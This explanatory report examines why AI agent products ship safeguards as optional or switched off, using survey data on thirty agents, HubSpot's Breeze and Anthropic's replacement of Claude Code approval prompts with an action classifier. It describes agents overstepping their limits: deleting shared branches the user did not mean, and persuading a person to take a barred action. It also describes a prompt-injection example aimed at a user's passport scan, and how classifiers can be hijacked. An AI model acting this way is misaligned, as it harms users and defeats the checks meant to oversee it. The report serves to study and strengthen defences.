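# Why available safeguards are missing or switched off in AI products

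## The safeguards and what it means to adopt them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, browsing websites or sending messages, with limited human involvement. A program that buys a train ticket is an agent in this sense, while a chatbot that only lists train times is not. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), a white paper published by OpenAI, treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on how difficult the goal is, how complex the environment is, how well the system adapts to the unexpected, and how far it can work without supervision. A single chat window can cover much of that range. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of thirty agents, points out that users may not foresee which of their requests will set off real actions on the web.

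Errors matter more when an AI system can act, because a wrong command may delete files before anyone notices, while a wrong sentence usually does harm only if someone relies on it. Developers have therefore built safeguards, which are technical features that prevent, catch or limit harm from an AI product's errors or misuse. Some products come with these features switched on, some offer them as options and some lack them. A default is the setting a product has before the user changes anything. A feature is opt-in if it stays off until the user or an administrator turns it on.

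### Five safeguards and the failures they address

A source citation is a link or reference attached to a claim so that the reader can check it. It addresses hallucination, in which a language model presents false or misleading information as fact. Citations in AI products often rely on retrieval-augmented generation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes this as drawing on outside material, such as web search results or a company database, while the system produces its answer. A citation does not itself prevent hallucination, and it helps only if the reader opens the link and the linked page supports the claim.

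Self-verification is a step in which the system checks its own answer or work before delivering it. It is meant to catch ordinary mistakes, such as bugs, wrong sums and misread instructions. A system can check code by running it. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that turns a user's instructions into code, runs the code, assesses the results and edits the code to improve them. A summary or a legal argument can't be run, so the system has to check it by producing more text, and the model that made the mistake may make it again. When a check fails, the system can try again or abstain, which means declining to answer because it is not confident enough. Two measures of a check's quality are the false-negative rate, which is the share of wrong answers or dangerous actions that it lets through, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of correct answers or harmless actions that it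 wrongly flags or blocks.

A confirmation prompt asks the user to approve an action before the agent carries it out. It suits actions that are difficult or impossible to undo, such as payments, deletions and sent messages, and it leaves the decision to the user, the only person who knows what they wanted. Its weakness is that users may not check requests carefully. Bengio and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system more than it deserves. People who must approve many requests, most of them harmless, also develop approval fatigue and stop reading them.

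A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and accounts an agent can reach. It contains damage whatever the cause, because it works even if nobody recognises that an action is bad. It also makes the agent less useful, because the agent cannot do errands that require access outside the sandbox. Sandboxes also have gaps. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that is barred from taking some action but can send email, and so persuades a person to take the action instead.

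An action classifier is a separate model that allows or blocks an agent's proposed actions in place of a human approver. It addresses dangerous actions that are too fast or too numerous for people to review. It can also catch the effects of prompt injection, in which someone tries to divert the agent from the user's task by hiding instructions in content it reads. The protection is incomplete because injected text that hijacks the agent may also hijack the classifier if the classifier reads the same text.

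### The safeguards in a hotel booking

Suppose a user asks an agent to find and book a hotel in Lisbon for two nights in May, with free cancellation and a price under €150 a night.

The agent searches and returns a shortlist. A link to the hotel's terms appears next to the words "free cancellation", and a user who follows this citation may find that the offer excludes the cheapest rate. Once the user has picked a hotel, the agent fills in the form and compares it with the request: two nights, May, the total with taxes. This self-verification step would reveal that a date picker had jumped to June.

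Suppose a review site the agent visited carries hidden text instructing any AI system to upload the user's passport scan to an outside address. If the agent runs in a sandbox without access to the user's files, it has no scan to upload. But if the user has given the agent access to the scan because the hotel asks for passport details, the sandbox no longer helps. An action classifier can still compare the proposed upload with the user's request for a hotel room and block the upload.

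The agent stops at the payment page, shows the hotel, dates, total and cancellation terms, and waits for approval. ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's agent for acting on websites, required approval at checkout when Staufer and colleagues documented it at the end of 2025.

These features only partly overlap. A sandbox strict enough to block every bad payment would also block the booking. A confirmation prompt catches a wrong total only if the user looks at the total, and a link to the hotel's terms does nothing about a stolen passport scan. These gaps are a reason to layer several measures so that one can fail without causing harm, which Bengio and colleagues call defence-in-depth.

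### Levels of adoption

Whether a product "has" a safeguard depends on what one counts as having it. Five levels of adoption are worth keeping apart:

- available: somebody has built the safeguard and it works well enough to use;
- shipped: the product contains it;
- on by default: a user who changes nothing gets it;
- left on: users and administrators do not turn it off;
- effective in use: it prevents or catches the harm it is there for.

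Products stop at different points on this list. Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit are platforms on which businesses build their own agents. Staufer and colleagues found that such platforms generally offer guardrails as optional modules, so the safeguards have shipped but are not on by default. HubSpot's Breeze, a similar builder for marketing and sales software, goes one level further by requiring approval for an agent's actions unless the person who configures the agent decides otherwise. However, agents triggered automatically by a change in the data can run in the background without approval. It is unknown how many customers run agents this way, because the survey drew on public documentation and correspondence with developers and did not test the products.

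A company can truthfully announce a feature that most of its users never encounter. An opt-in sandbox may work very well, but only for the few people who turn it on. Separating these levels also helps explain why safeguards are missing or switched off, because different people make the decision at each one. The company that builds the product decides what ships and what is on by default, and its customers decide whether to leave the feature on. Its effectiveness depends on both decisions and on how much attention a tired person can still give it.

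### Who can add a safeguard, and why nobody may

Four parties can add a safeguard. The model developer trains the underlying AI model. The product developer builds the application around it, including its tools, screens and settings. The deployer is the business or person who puts the product to use, and the user gives it a task. Shavit and colleagues distinguish only three parties, because their "system deployer" both builds and operates the application. One company often fills several roles. OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT Agent and builds the product, whereas a start-up that sells a scheduling assistant on top of OpenAI's model controls the interface and instructions but not the model.

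Shavit and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an example in which a user outside Japan tells an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The model developer could have trained a more reliable model. The system deployer could have blocked purchases without explicit approval. The user could have declined to let a system with known faults make purchases, and even the airline could have required a human buyer's consent. Any one of these steps would have prevented the purchase, so each party can blame the others for not acting.

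Knowledge, like responsibility, is divided among the companies involved. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know which button on a hotel's website charges the card. The product developer may know that, but cannot foresee every business that will use the product. Staufer and colleagues make this point about Breeze, noting that HubSpot cannot anticipate every setting in which customers will run their agents, and the customers cannot inspect how the model behaves. A travel agency might switch off the confirmation prompt to speed up bookings, and the traveller would have no setting to switch it back on.

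It is also unclear who should act. Shavit and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on the setting. For an agent that makes medical diagnoses, more of the responsibility may fall on the doctor when a hospital uses it, and more on the app's developer when consumers use the same agent to diagnose themselves. More generally, they propose that society agree on baseline practices for each party, so that people can tell after an accident who didn't follow them, and that at least one person or organisation be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm.

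### What OpenAI's white paper proposed in 2023

These features were all identified early. Shavit and colleagues judged that systems such as GPT-4 could then complete only a limited range of real-world tasks, but they already proposed that users should have to authorise consequential actions, such as a large irreversible payment. They also warned that users need enough context to understand what they are approving, and that users who face many requests must decide each one quickly. They left open whether minimum review times could keep users from approving requests without scrutiny.

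They suggested default assumptions that hold unless the user says otherwise, such as "users prefer if I don't spend their money." Where the user's wishes are unclear, the agent would take the least disruptive action that still achieves the goal, or ask. They also suggested a log of the agent's actions, which slows the work less than requiring approval does and suits actions that the user can reverse. A second AI system would review the agent's reasoning and actions, which is close to what today's action classifier does. They wanted users to be able to stop an agent at any time.

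The white paper offered these as building blocks for debate and did not commit OpenAI to shipping them. It also did not cover how to protect agents from hijacking by attackers, though it described this as likely to be a significant challenge. Even so, ignorance of the basic ideas cannot explain why a later product lacks a confirmation prompt.

### Uneven use across the industry

Bengio and colleagues reviewed evidence published before December 2025 and found that technical safeguards differ in how widely developers use them, how effective they are, and how well they are proven in the real world. Almost all developers of leading models use adversarial training, in which they attack their own model and train it to resist. But tools that interpret a model's internal workings, or prove mathematically that it will behave in a certain way, have seen little use in products. Developers also apply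 different safeguards and vary widely in how much they disclose about them. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the existence of an effective safeguard does not ensure safety, because "adoption and implementation can vary across developers and deployment contexts." The second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) had similarly found that companies' measures were "often applied inconsistently."

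These broad judgments show that safeguards are used unevenly, but much of the evidence behind them concerns deliberate misuse, such as attempts to extract instructions for weapons. They do not include a count of how many products cite sources or ask before paying, or establish why one company adds a feature that another leaves out.

### Candidate explanations

At least six explanations could account for a missing or disabled safeguard, and several may apply to the same product.

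- Technical immaturity. The safeguard may not work well enough to ship. Shavit and colleagues doubted in 2023 that existing sandboxes could contain highly capable agents, and Bengio and colleagues still find limited evidence on how well safeguards perform across real uses.
- Running cost. Checking takes computing power. If the same model reviews everything the agent writes, Shavit and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the system may double, and rise further if the reviewing model writes out its reasoning each time. A smaller reviewer costs less and may miss more.
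- Friction for users. Every question interrupts the person who delegated the task in order to be rid of it, and questions about preferences can also intrude on privacy.
- Competition. A company that pays for checks can lose customers to one that does not. Shavit and colleagues imagine software firms that each drop human review of AI-written code because they believe a rival has done so, until all of them have insecure code that none of them wanted. Bengio and colleagues describe the same pressure on developers who delay a release for more testing.
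- Internal metrics. A company may judge a feature or a release by numbers, such as user ratings, that do not register the harm in question. Training has a version of this problem: Bengio and colleagues call positive human feedback a flawed proxy for good behaviour, since models trained on it sometimes pander to the user.
- Harm that falls on someone else. The company that would pay for the safeguard may not bear the loss when it is missing. Bengio and colleagues class this as a market failure and expect it to be worst where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

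## What thirty AI agents document about their safeguards

The AI Agent Index is the closest thing to a count of safeguards across AI products. In it, Staufer and colleagues describe thirty prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. They released it in February 2026 and later revised the figures. A peer-reviewed version appeared in June in the proceedings of ACM FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

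### How the researchers chose and described the agents

The thirty agents were chosen from 95 candidates, which were found with the help of language models and checked against other catalogues of agents. To count as an agent, a product had to work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal by making at least three tool calls on its own, change things in its environment and handle loosely worded tasks. It also had to be prominent, meaning that it had a developer worth at least $1 billion, 10,000 searches or 20,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub. The product had to be publicly available, usable without software engineering skills and general-purpose. The general-purpose requirement ruled out tools that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, qualified because it can also do other work on a computer.

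Of the thirty products that passed, twelve are chat applications with tools, five are browser-based agents and thirteen are enterprise platforms, on which businesses typically build their own agents. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, including its price and approval requirements, for a total of 1,350 entries. Each annotator handled particular fields across all the products to keep the standard consistent, and a second person reviewed every entry.

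The researchers read public documents and, where they could, opened accounts to look at the interfaces, but they ran no tests. They sent the companies the draft entries and gave them four weeks to correct mistakes. Only 4 of 30 replied with substantive comments.

In the survey, "none found" means that the researchers found no public information about a feature, while "none" means that they confirmed its absence. A company may have safeguards it doesn't describe, and those it does describe may work badly. Public documents are good evidence that a feature has shipped, and they sometimes reveal the default, but they give little information about how many customers leave the feature on or how much harm it prevents. The survey also has no field for source citation or self-verification, so it mainly provides evidence about confirmation prompts, sandboxes and guardrails, the researchers' broad term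 for measures against harmful actions.

### What the 135 empty entries measure

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, which gives 240 entries for the thirty products. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of those entries.

| Type of product | Products | Safety entries | Empty entries | Share empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 13 | 104 | 69 | 66% |
| Browser | 5 | 40 | 24 | 60% |
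| Chat | 12 | 96 | 42 | 44% |
| All | 30 | 240 | 135 | 56% |

The gap between enterprise and browser agents is too small to mean much. In the February figures, reported in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, browser agents were slightly worse than enterprise agents, at 64% against 63%. The revision reversed the order. The survey includes only five browser agents, so a single entry moves their share by 2.5 percentage points. Chat agents are clearly better in both versions.

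The 135 empty entries in the table mostly reflect how much evidence developers publish about safety, so they do not show that 56% of safeguards are missing. Only two of the eight fields, guardrails and sandboxing, describe protections inside the product. The other six cover the risks the developer assessed, its own test results, outside testing, benchmark scores, arrangements for reporting flaws, and known incidents. An empty entry for incidents may mean that nobody has reported one. The count excludes approval requirements and stop controls, which are in another part of the survey.

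The AI Agent Index found no internal safety results for 25 of the thirty agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have their own system card, a document in which the developer sets out an AI system's risks and test results. Of the thirteen agents with the highest levels of autonomy, these four are also the only ones whose developers disclose safety evaluations of the agent itself, according to the Index's *Further Details* page.

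Many other developers rely on tests of the underlying language model. In the University of Cambridge's announcement, Leon Staufer, who led the survey, objected that an agent's behaviour also depends on its planning, tools, memory and policies. A model that reliably refuses to write malware in a chat window may still delete the wrong folder once it has access to a file system.

Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields. Moonshot AI's agent and Manus had information in one field each. But thorough disclosure does not prove a product is safe, and Claude Code's entry lists a cyber-espionage campaign among its known incidents.

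### Which protections the products have

Staufer and colleagues found no documented guardrails for nine of the thirty agents. Developers document a sandbox or similar isolation for nine agents, mainly command-line tools and browser agents. Eight consumer-facing products limit what the agent's tools may do, and seven have defences against prompt injection.

When agents ask the user for confirmation depends on the kind of work they do. Three command-line agents, which carry out typed commands on a computer, ask before sensitive operations such as editing a file or running a command. Four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. A plausible reason is that a browser agent may click dozens of times to complete one form, and approving every click would be more work for the user than filling in the form.

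A stop control interrupts nobody until someone uses it, so friction cannot explain why one is missing. The developers of twenty of the thirty agents document a way to pause or stop them. The survey lists four agents that run autonomously with no documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Some of these may have a stop option that their developers did not document. On other enterprise platforms, a business can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. A business that depends on its agents will hesitate to do either when only one is misbehaving.

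The products also differ in how much they show of what an agent did. Ten show a detailed trace of the agent's actions and reasoning, and six show a summary of the reasoning without the details of each tool call. For many enterprise agents, the researchers could not tell from public information whether a customer can monitor individual runs. When an agent works unattended, a log may be the only way to find out which records a faulty run changed.

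### Why enterprise platforms differ

Consumer products generally have built-in safeguards, while platforms for building agents leave customers to set up many of their own. The documentation for seven of the thirteen enterprise products describes options for setting up guardrails but no sandboxing or containment.

Part of the reason is how businesses use these platforms. Staufer and colleagues grade autonomy on five levels. At level 1, the user directs the work and the system helps on request. At level 4, the user steps in only when the agent hits an obstacle, and at level 5, the user can only watch. An employee who designs an agent on an enterprise platform works at level 1 or 2, choosing its tools, instructions and triggers. Once deployed, the same agent often runs at levels 3 to 5. A new email or a change in a database starts it, and it works without human involvement. The researchers found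 this pattern on six platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio, Google Gemini Enterprise and OpenAI's AgentKit.

Confirmation prompts are poorly suited to agents that run unattended. If an email starts an agent at three in the morning, nobody is there to approve its next step. The agent must either wait, which removes much of the benefit of automation, or continue without approval.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before checkout, while its AgentKit offers guardrails as optional modules. OpenAI evidently knows how to build an approval step, so the customer's role explains the difference better than technical immaturity does. OpenAI designs ChatGPT Agent itself, whereas an AgentKit customer decides what the agent is for, which systems it can reach and whether anyone will be present when it runs.

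Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce, two other large builders, fit the same pattern, but there is little evidence about their defaults. The survey establishes that deployed Copilot Studio agents can respond to events without human involvement. For Agentforce, it adds only that Salesforce offers optional guardrail modules and publishes little about built-in protections. Neither finding shows which protections are on in a newly created agent, and both describe the products at the end of 2025.

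GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has been more explicit about the default in a different product, its Copilot coding agent. When the agent changes a program, GitHub can test the result with automated jobs called Actions workflows. These jobs may have access to passwords and other secrets, so GitHub requires a person to approve them first. In *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), GitHub acknowledged that waiting for approval slows the work and gave repository administrators a setting to skip it. Approval remains the default, and administrators can weigh the delay against what the jobs in their repository can access.

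### Approval in HubSpot Breeze

HubSpot builds its software around a database of a company's customers and deals. Its Breeze agents research prospects, answer support questions and update records in that database. A company sets up an agent by filling in a template and choosing tools, without writing code. Staufer and colleagues observe that Breeze works mainly with internal databases and tools, which limits the harm it can do outside the company. Inside the company, the main constraints are each tool's permissions and users' roles.

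Each tool has its own approval setting. HubSpot's *Use tools in Breeze studio* (2026) sorts tools into those that get data, those that generate content and those that take action, such as updating a record or publishing a page. Tools that take action require approval by default, but a switch labelled "Review before running this tool" can turn this requirement off.

The default is less clear for the built-in tool that writes to customer records. HubSpot's *Use assistants and agents in Breeze studio* (2026) explains how to turn on the review switch for that tool, which suggests that it may be off by default. If so, the statement that Breeze requires approval by default is true for some of its actions but not for one of the most important.

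Suppose a sales team wants an agent to read each incoming enquiry, judge how promising it is and update the customer's record. With review switched on, an employee sees every proposed update and can reject a bad one. The team then sets the agent to start whenever an enquiry arrives, which HubSpot allows up to 1,000 times a day. If each review took fifteen seconds, checking 1,000 updates would take more than four hours, and the employee would probably stop reading long before the end, so the team has a reason to switch review off. If the agent then misreads a common phrase, it can make the same mistake in hundreds of records before anyone checks.

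Other controls reduce that risk without involving a person at each step. The daily limit caps the number of bad runs, whatever caused them. HubSpot also prevents customers from enrolling all their existing records in bulk when they publish an agent, and it lets them choose who receives notifications about automated runs. These notifications arrive only after the agent has acted, so their value depends on how easily the team can restore the old records.

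HubSpot has since changed the product. PPC Land's *HubSpot agent cuts 350 hours a year for Ignite Reading* (2026) dates the public beta of its successor, agent builder, to 23 July. HubSpot's *Create and customize agents in the agent builder* (2026) explains how to let an agent write to customer records but does not mention a review switch, though the switch may still exist. The instructions give more space to steps before the agent goes live, such as restricting who can edit it and testing it on sample inputs. Tests do not use the credits customers pay for, so customers have no financial reason to skip them. Customers can also cap an agent's credit spending, which protects their budget and indirectly restricts a runaway agent.

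The same shift occurs when a customer asks HubSpot's AI assistant to build the agent. According to HubSpot's *Build agents with Breeze Assistant* (2026), the assistant proposes a goal, a set of actions and sources of information, and the customer confirms the configuration. This is a real check, made when somebody is paying attention, but it covers what the agent may do in general, so an employee who approves an agent that updates records has not approved any particular update.

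HubSpot's agents can also be triggered in more ways than before. *Create workflows in Agent Hub* (HubSpot, 2026) describes how customers can run agents inside workflows that start on a schedule, on a Slack message or on an event in another outside application. Customers can also turn a workflow off, so Breeze's successor has at least one of the stop controls that the survey did not find documented for Breeze.

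### Whether customers or vendors gain from optional safeguards

One commercial explanation for optional safeguards is that buyers want to save time on their own terms. On the sales page for HubSpot's *Agent Builder*, one customer expects a single automation to save roughly 350 hours a year, and HubSpot promises, "You set the guardrails; your agents work inside them." Each approval would reduce the time saved. HubSpot also charges credits for custom agents, so it earns more when customers run them more often. This gives the company a reason to make unattended use easy, but there is no evidence that it chose any default for that reason, and its requirement of permission for tools that take action suggests otherwise.

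Vendors also often use compliance certificates to reassure corporate buyers. Staufer and colleagues found no documented compliance standard for five of the thirty agents, and no documented AI safety framework for ten. SOC 2, a common certificate, comes from an independent audit of how a company protects its customers' data. The audit is useful to a buyer about to share a customer database, but it does not establish whether an agent will update the right record.

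HubSpot follows this pattern. Its *Breeze Agents* page links each agent to three sets of security and risk guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, and OWASP, a security organisation. HubSpot also commissioned a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, but Staufer and colleagues found no published methodology or results. A purchasing department can check a list of certificates in minutes, while testing an agent on its own data takes time and skill. A vendor may therefore win more sales with another certificate than with a better approval step.

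Optional safeguards also move responsibility to the customer. If an agent does damage after a customer has switched off review, HubSpot can point out that the customer made that choice. This may or may not protect a vendor in court, but in practice the customer has to decide which actions need approval and what to do when something goes wrong. Staufer and colleagues found that enterprise platforms also generally leave it to the customer to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system.

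This leaves customers with considerable work. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance for companies deploying agents, written by specialists from Amazon's cloud business AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They advise companies to block every tool call unless a rule permits it, send high-impact actions to a person however confident the system is, and keep backups that the agent cannot reach. They also recommend automatic cut-offs that suspend an agent when it crosses a set threshold. A bank's security team could do all this, but a small firm that chose a no-code agent builder because it has no programmers probably could not. Help Net Security also cites McKinsey figures that put AI adoption at 80% of organisations and AI governance at 10%, which suggests that many buyers are not ready for this responsibility.

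The vendors' main defence is that a platform company cannot foresee every use of its product, a point Staufer and colleagues make about HubSpot. The defence is a strong one, because deleting records would be a disaster for one agent but is the purpose of another that cleans up duplicates. A platform that blocked all deletion would be useless for cleaning up duplicates, and if it asked users to confirm each deletion, they would get used to clicking "yes" automatically.

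However, uncertainty about how customers will use a platform is a much better reason to make safeguards adjustable than to leave them off at the start. HubSpot can distinguish tools that read records from tools that change them without knowing what a customer is building, and it already uses that distinction to decide which tools require permission. GitHub likewise requires approval until an administrator who knows the repository removes that requirement. Some protections can be provided with even less foresight. A stop control, a log of changes and a cap on daily runs are useful whether an agent sorts sales enquiries or deletes duplicates, and none of them requires an employee to be awake when the agent starts.

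## Approval prompts in Claude Code and their replacement by automatic review

Anthropic has measured approval fatigue among users of its coding agent, Claude Code, which used to ask for approval before nearly everything it did. In August 2026 the company ended that default on its consumer and team plans and had an action classifier decide instead. Anthropic argues that this made the product safer. If that is right, removing a confirmation prompt can protect users better, and judging products by their number of prompts would wrongly count the change as a loss of protection.

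### From a prompt for every command to automatic review

Claude Code works in a programmer's own files and runs shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer, from running a test to erasing a disk. Anthropic's March 2026 launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, describes the default at the time, which was for the agent to ask for approval before every file write and shell command. Programmers who found this tiresome could confine the agent to a sandbox or skip the prompts with a setting called "--dangerously-skip-permissions". Anthropic advised against using that setting outside an isolated environment.

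Anthropic intended auto mode as a middle path. It first released the mode as an optional research preview for team customers, and still recommended running it in isolation. Five months later, on 7 August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. On 22 October it added that most other Claude apps would follow on the same plans within a week.

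In August, auto mode remained opt-in on the Enterprise plan and for customers who reach Claude through the programming interface or a cloud provider, so that administrators had time to review the change. The September edition of *Choose a permission mode*, part of Anthropic's product documentation, still listed Manual as the starting mode for all of these customers. The 2 December edition lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor from version 2.1.283 onwards, and no longer restricts this default to particular plans. This wording appears to cover Enterprise customers too, though their administrators can set a different default or remove auto mode.

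The old prompts are still available in Manual mode, one of six permission modes.

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files in the project |
| Accept edits | Also edit files and run common file commands in the project |
| Plan | Explore and propose a plan, with edits blocked until the user approves it |
| Auto | Nearly everything, subject to the classifier |
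| Don't ask | Only what the user approved in advance; it refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no classifier |

### Approval fatigue and the exceptions users made

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are harmless and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them too. A more telling comparison from Anthropic is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, but 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans are surely matters of taste, but they show that the same people will push back when they have an opinion about the question.

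Many users had also turned off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules are broader than they look. A rule that allows any command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes files. Anthropic reports that 43% have rules of this kind and another 5% allow every shell command, but does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

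OpenAI found the same habit among internal users of Codex, its coding agent. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that a sizable minority of these users had allowed all commands beginning with "python". These users worked at an AI company and had more reason than most to know what such a rule permits.

Two academic studies from outside the companies have examined the problem. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reviewing requests defeats the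 purpose of a fast tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

The respondents tried to save their attention for the requests that mattered. Three quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is sensible, but they have to notice that a request is unusual before deciding whether to read it.

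In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (November 2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, about four fifths of whom used Claude Code. They asked about seven types of agent action, and 64% said they often approve at least one type without close review. The figure was 36% for access to the internet and outside services, and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without scrutiny, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Wu and colleagues suggest that careful code review doesn't carry over to approving commands because a reviewer can reread a code change and see exactly what is different, whereas someone approving a command has to predict effects that haven't happened yet and may leave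 no trace in the code.

Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They do not claim that awareness causes carelessness, but the result gives little support to the idea that warnings or training would make developers review actions more carefully. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action.

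Both studies rely on volunteers describing their own habits, and neither tested whether anyone would catch a dangerous command. Approving a familiar, low-risk request without reading it closely can also be reasonable. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so a vendor shouldn't treat it as evidence that users want the software to decide for them. On that reading, the 97% figure shows that the prompts were failing but not that users wanted to give up control.

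### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also from March, explains that many actions don't go through the classifier. Claude Code can read and search files without review. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because version control software lets the programmer inspect and undo those edits. The classifier reviews other actions, such as shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

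Review has two stages. A fast filter gives a single yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the agent continues without a noticeable pause. If it flags the action, the same model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. Anthropic therefore uses the slower, more careful check only on the small share of actions that the filter flags.

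The classifier mainly judges whether the user authorised the action. Suppose a programmer tells Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent finds old branches on the team's shared server and tries to delete them. Auto mode is designed to block this, because the deletion is irreversible and the programmer may have meant only the copies on their own machine. More than twenty default rules cover other risks, such as sending internal data to outside services, turning off logging and changing shared systems.

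Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from the classifier, so the agent cannot use them to get a bad action approved. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, which reduces the classifier's exposure to prompt injection. Without this information, the classifier sometimes cannot tell that an action is legitimate. A separate scan checks incoming material for hidden instructions and warns the agent when it finds something suspicious.

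When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and returns control to the user. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one extra attempt and doesn't interrupt the user.

Auto mode also suspends the broadest exceptions that users wrote for themselves, including the "python" rules. This adds a check where those users had none. Auto mode also adds a check for users who switch from bypass mode, the group Anthropic originally built it for.

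### How people and the classifier compared

Anthropic's most direct evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the dangerous command never ran.

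The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue predicts this decline, which is hard to explain by incompetence alone.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers caught only six that the classifier allowed. It follows that both caught 137 and both missed 110. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone, but would have kept every prompt.

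Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live company database. The agent caused serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

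This second comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. The percentages describe flagged sessions, so they are poor evidence of the risk in an ordinary one. A model also did the grading. Users chose their own mode, and those who follow the recommendation in Anthropic's documentation will use Manual mode for sensitive work, where a mistake does the most damage.

In Anthropic's results from March, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone further than an employee wanted. That is about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' work. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had correctly identified the danger but mistaken something the user said earlier for permission.

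In the March figures, the fast filter on its own missed 6.6% of the 52 cases and blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the slower second stage cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Anthropic chose the version that lets more dangerous actions through because users would have found a stricter classifier too disruptive.

### An example with 10,000 actions

Suppose Claude Code proposes 10,000 actions and ten of them are dangerous. If the rates above applied, the results would be as follows.

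| Reviewer | Dangerous actions missed, out of 10 | Harmless actions blocked, out of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| Person, average rate | 8.6 | Not reported |
| Person after 50 or more prompts | 9.5 | Not reported |
| Classifier, August miss rate | 1.1 | About 40 |
| Classifier, March miss rate | 1.7 | About 40 |

The human rates and the classifier's August rate come from planted commands in the tester study, while the March miss rate and the false-positive rate come from Anthropic employees' work. The company has modified the classifier since March, so its current false-positive rate may differ. The number of dangerous actions is hypothetical, and real users may see far fewer.

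The example also holds the number of actions constant, although auto mode is meant to let the agent do more. At these rates, an agent in auto mode would take as many unchecked dangerous actions as a manually supervised one if it carried out nearly eight times as many actions overall. A programmer who used to approve an hour's work each afternoon and now runs several agents overnight could plausibly reach that point, and the total risk to their files would then be no lower than before, even though each action was less risky.

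### Weaknesses in the case for the change

Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these studies, and it had a product to launch. It published some unfavorable results, including the 17% miss rate, but no independent team has yet repeated the tester experiment.

The testers also had little to lose, because they were working in somebody else's test environment. A programmer who could lose a week of their own work would presumably look harder at a command that deletes it, so the study probably understates how well people review commands in real projects. But even if programmers working on their own code caught dangerous commands four times as often as the testers did, they would still catch only about 54% of them.

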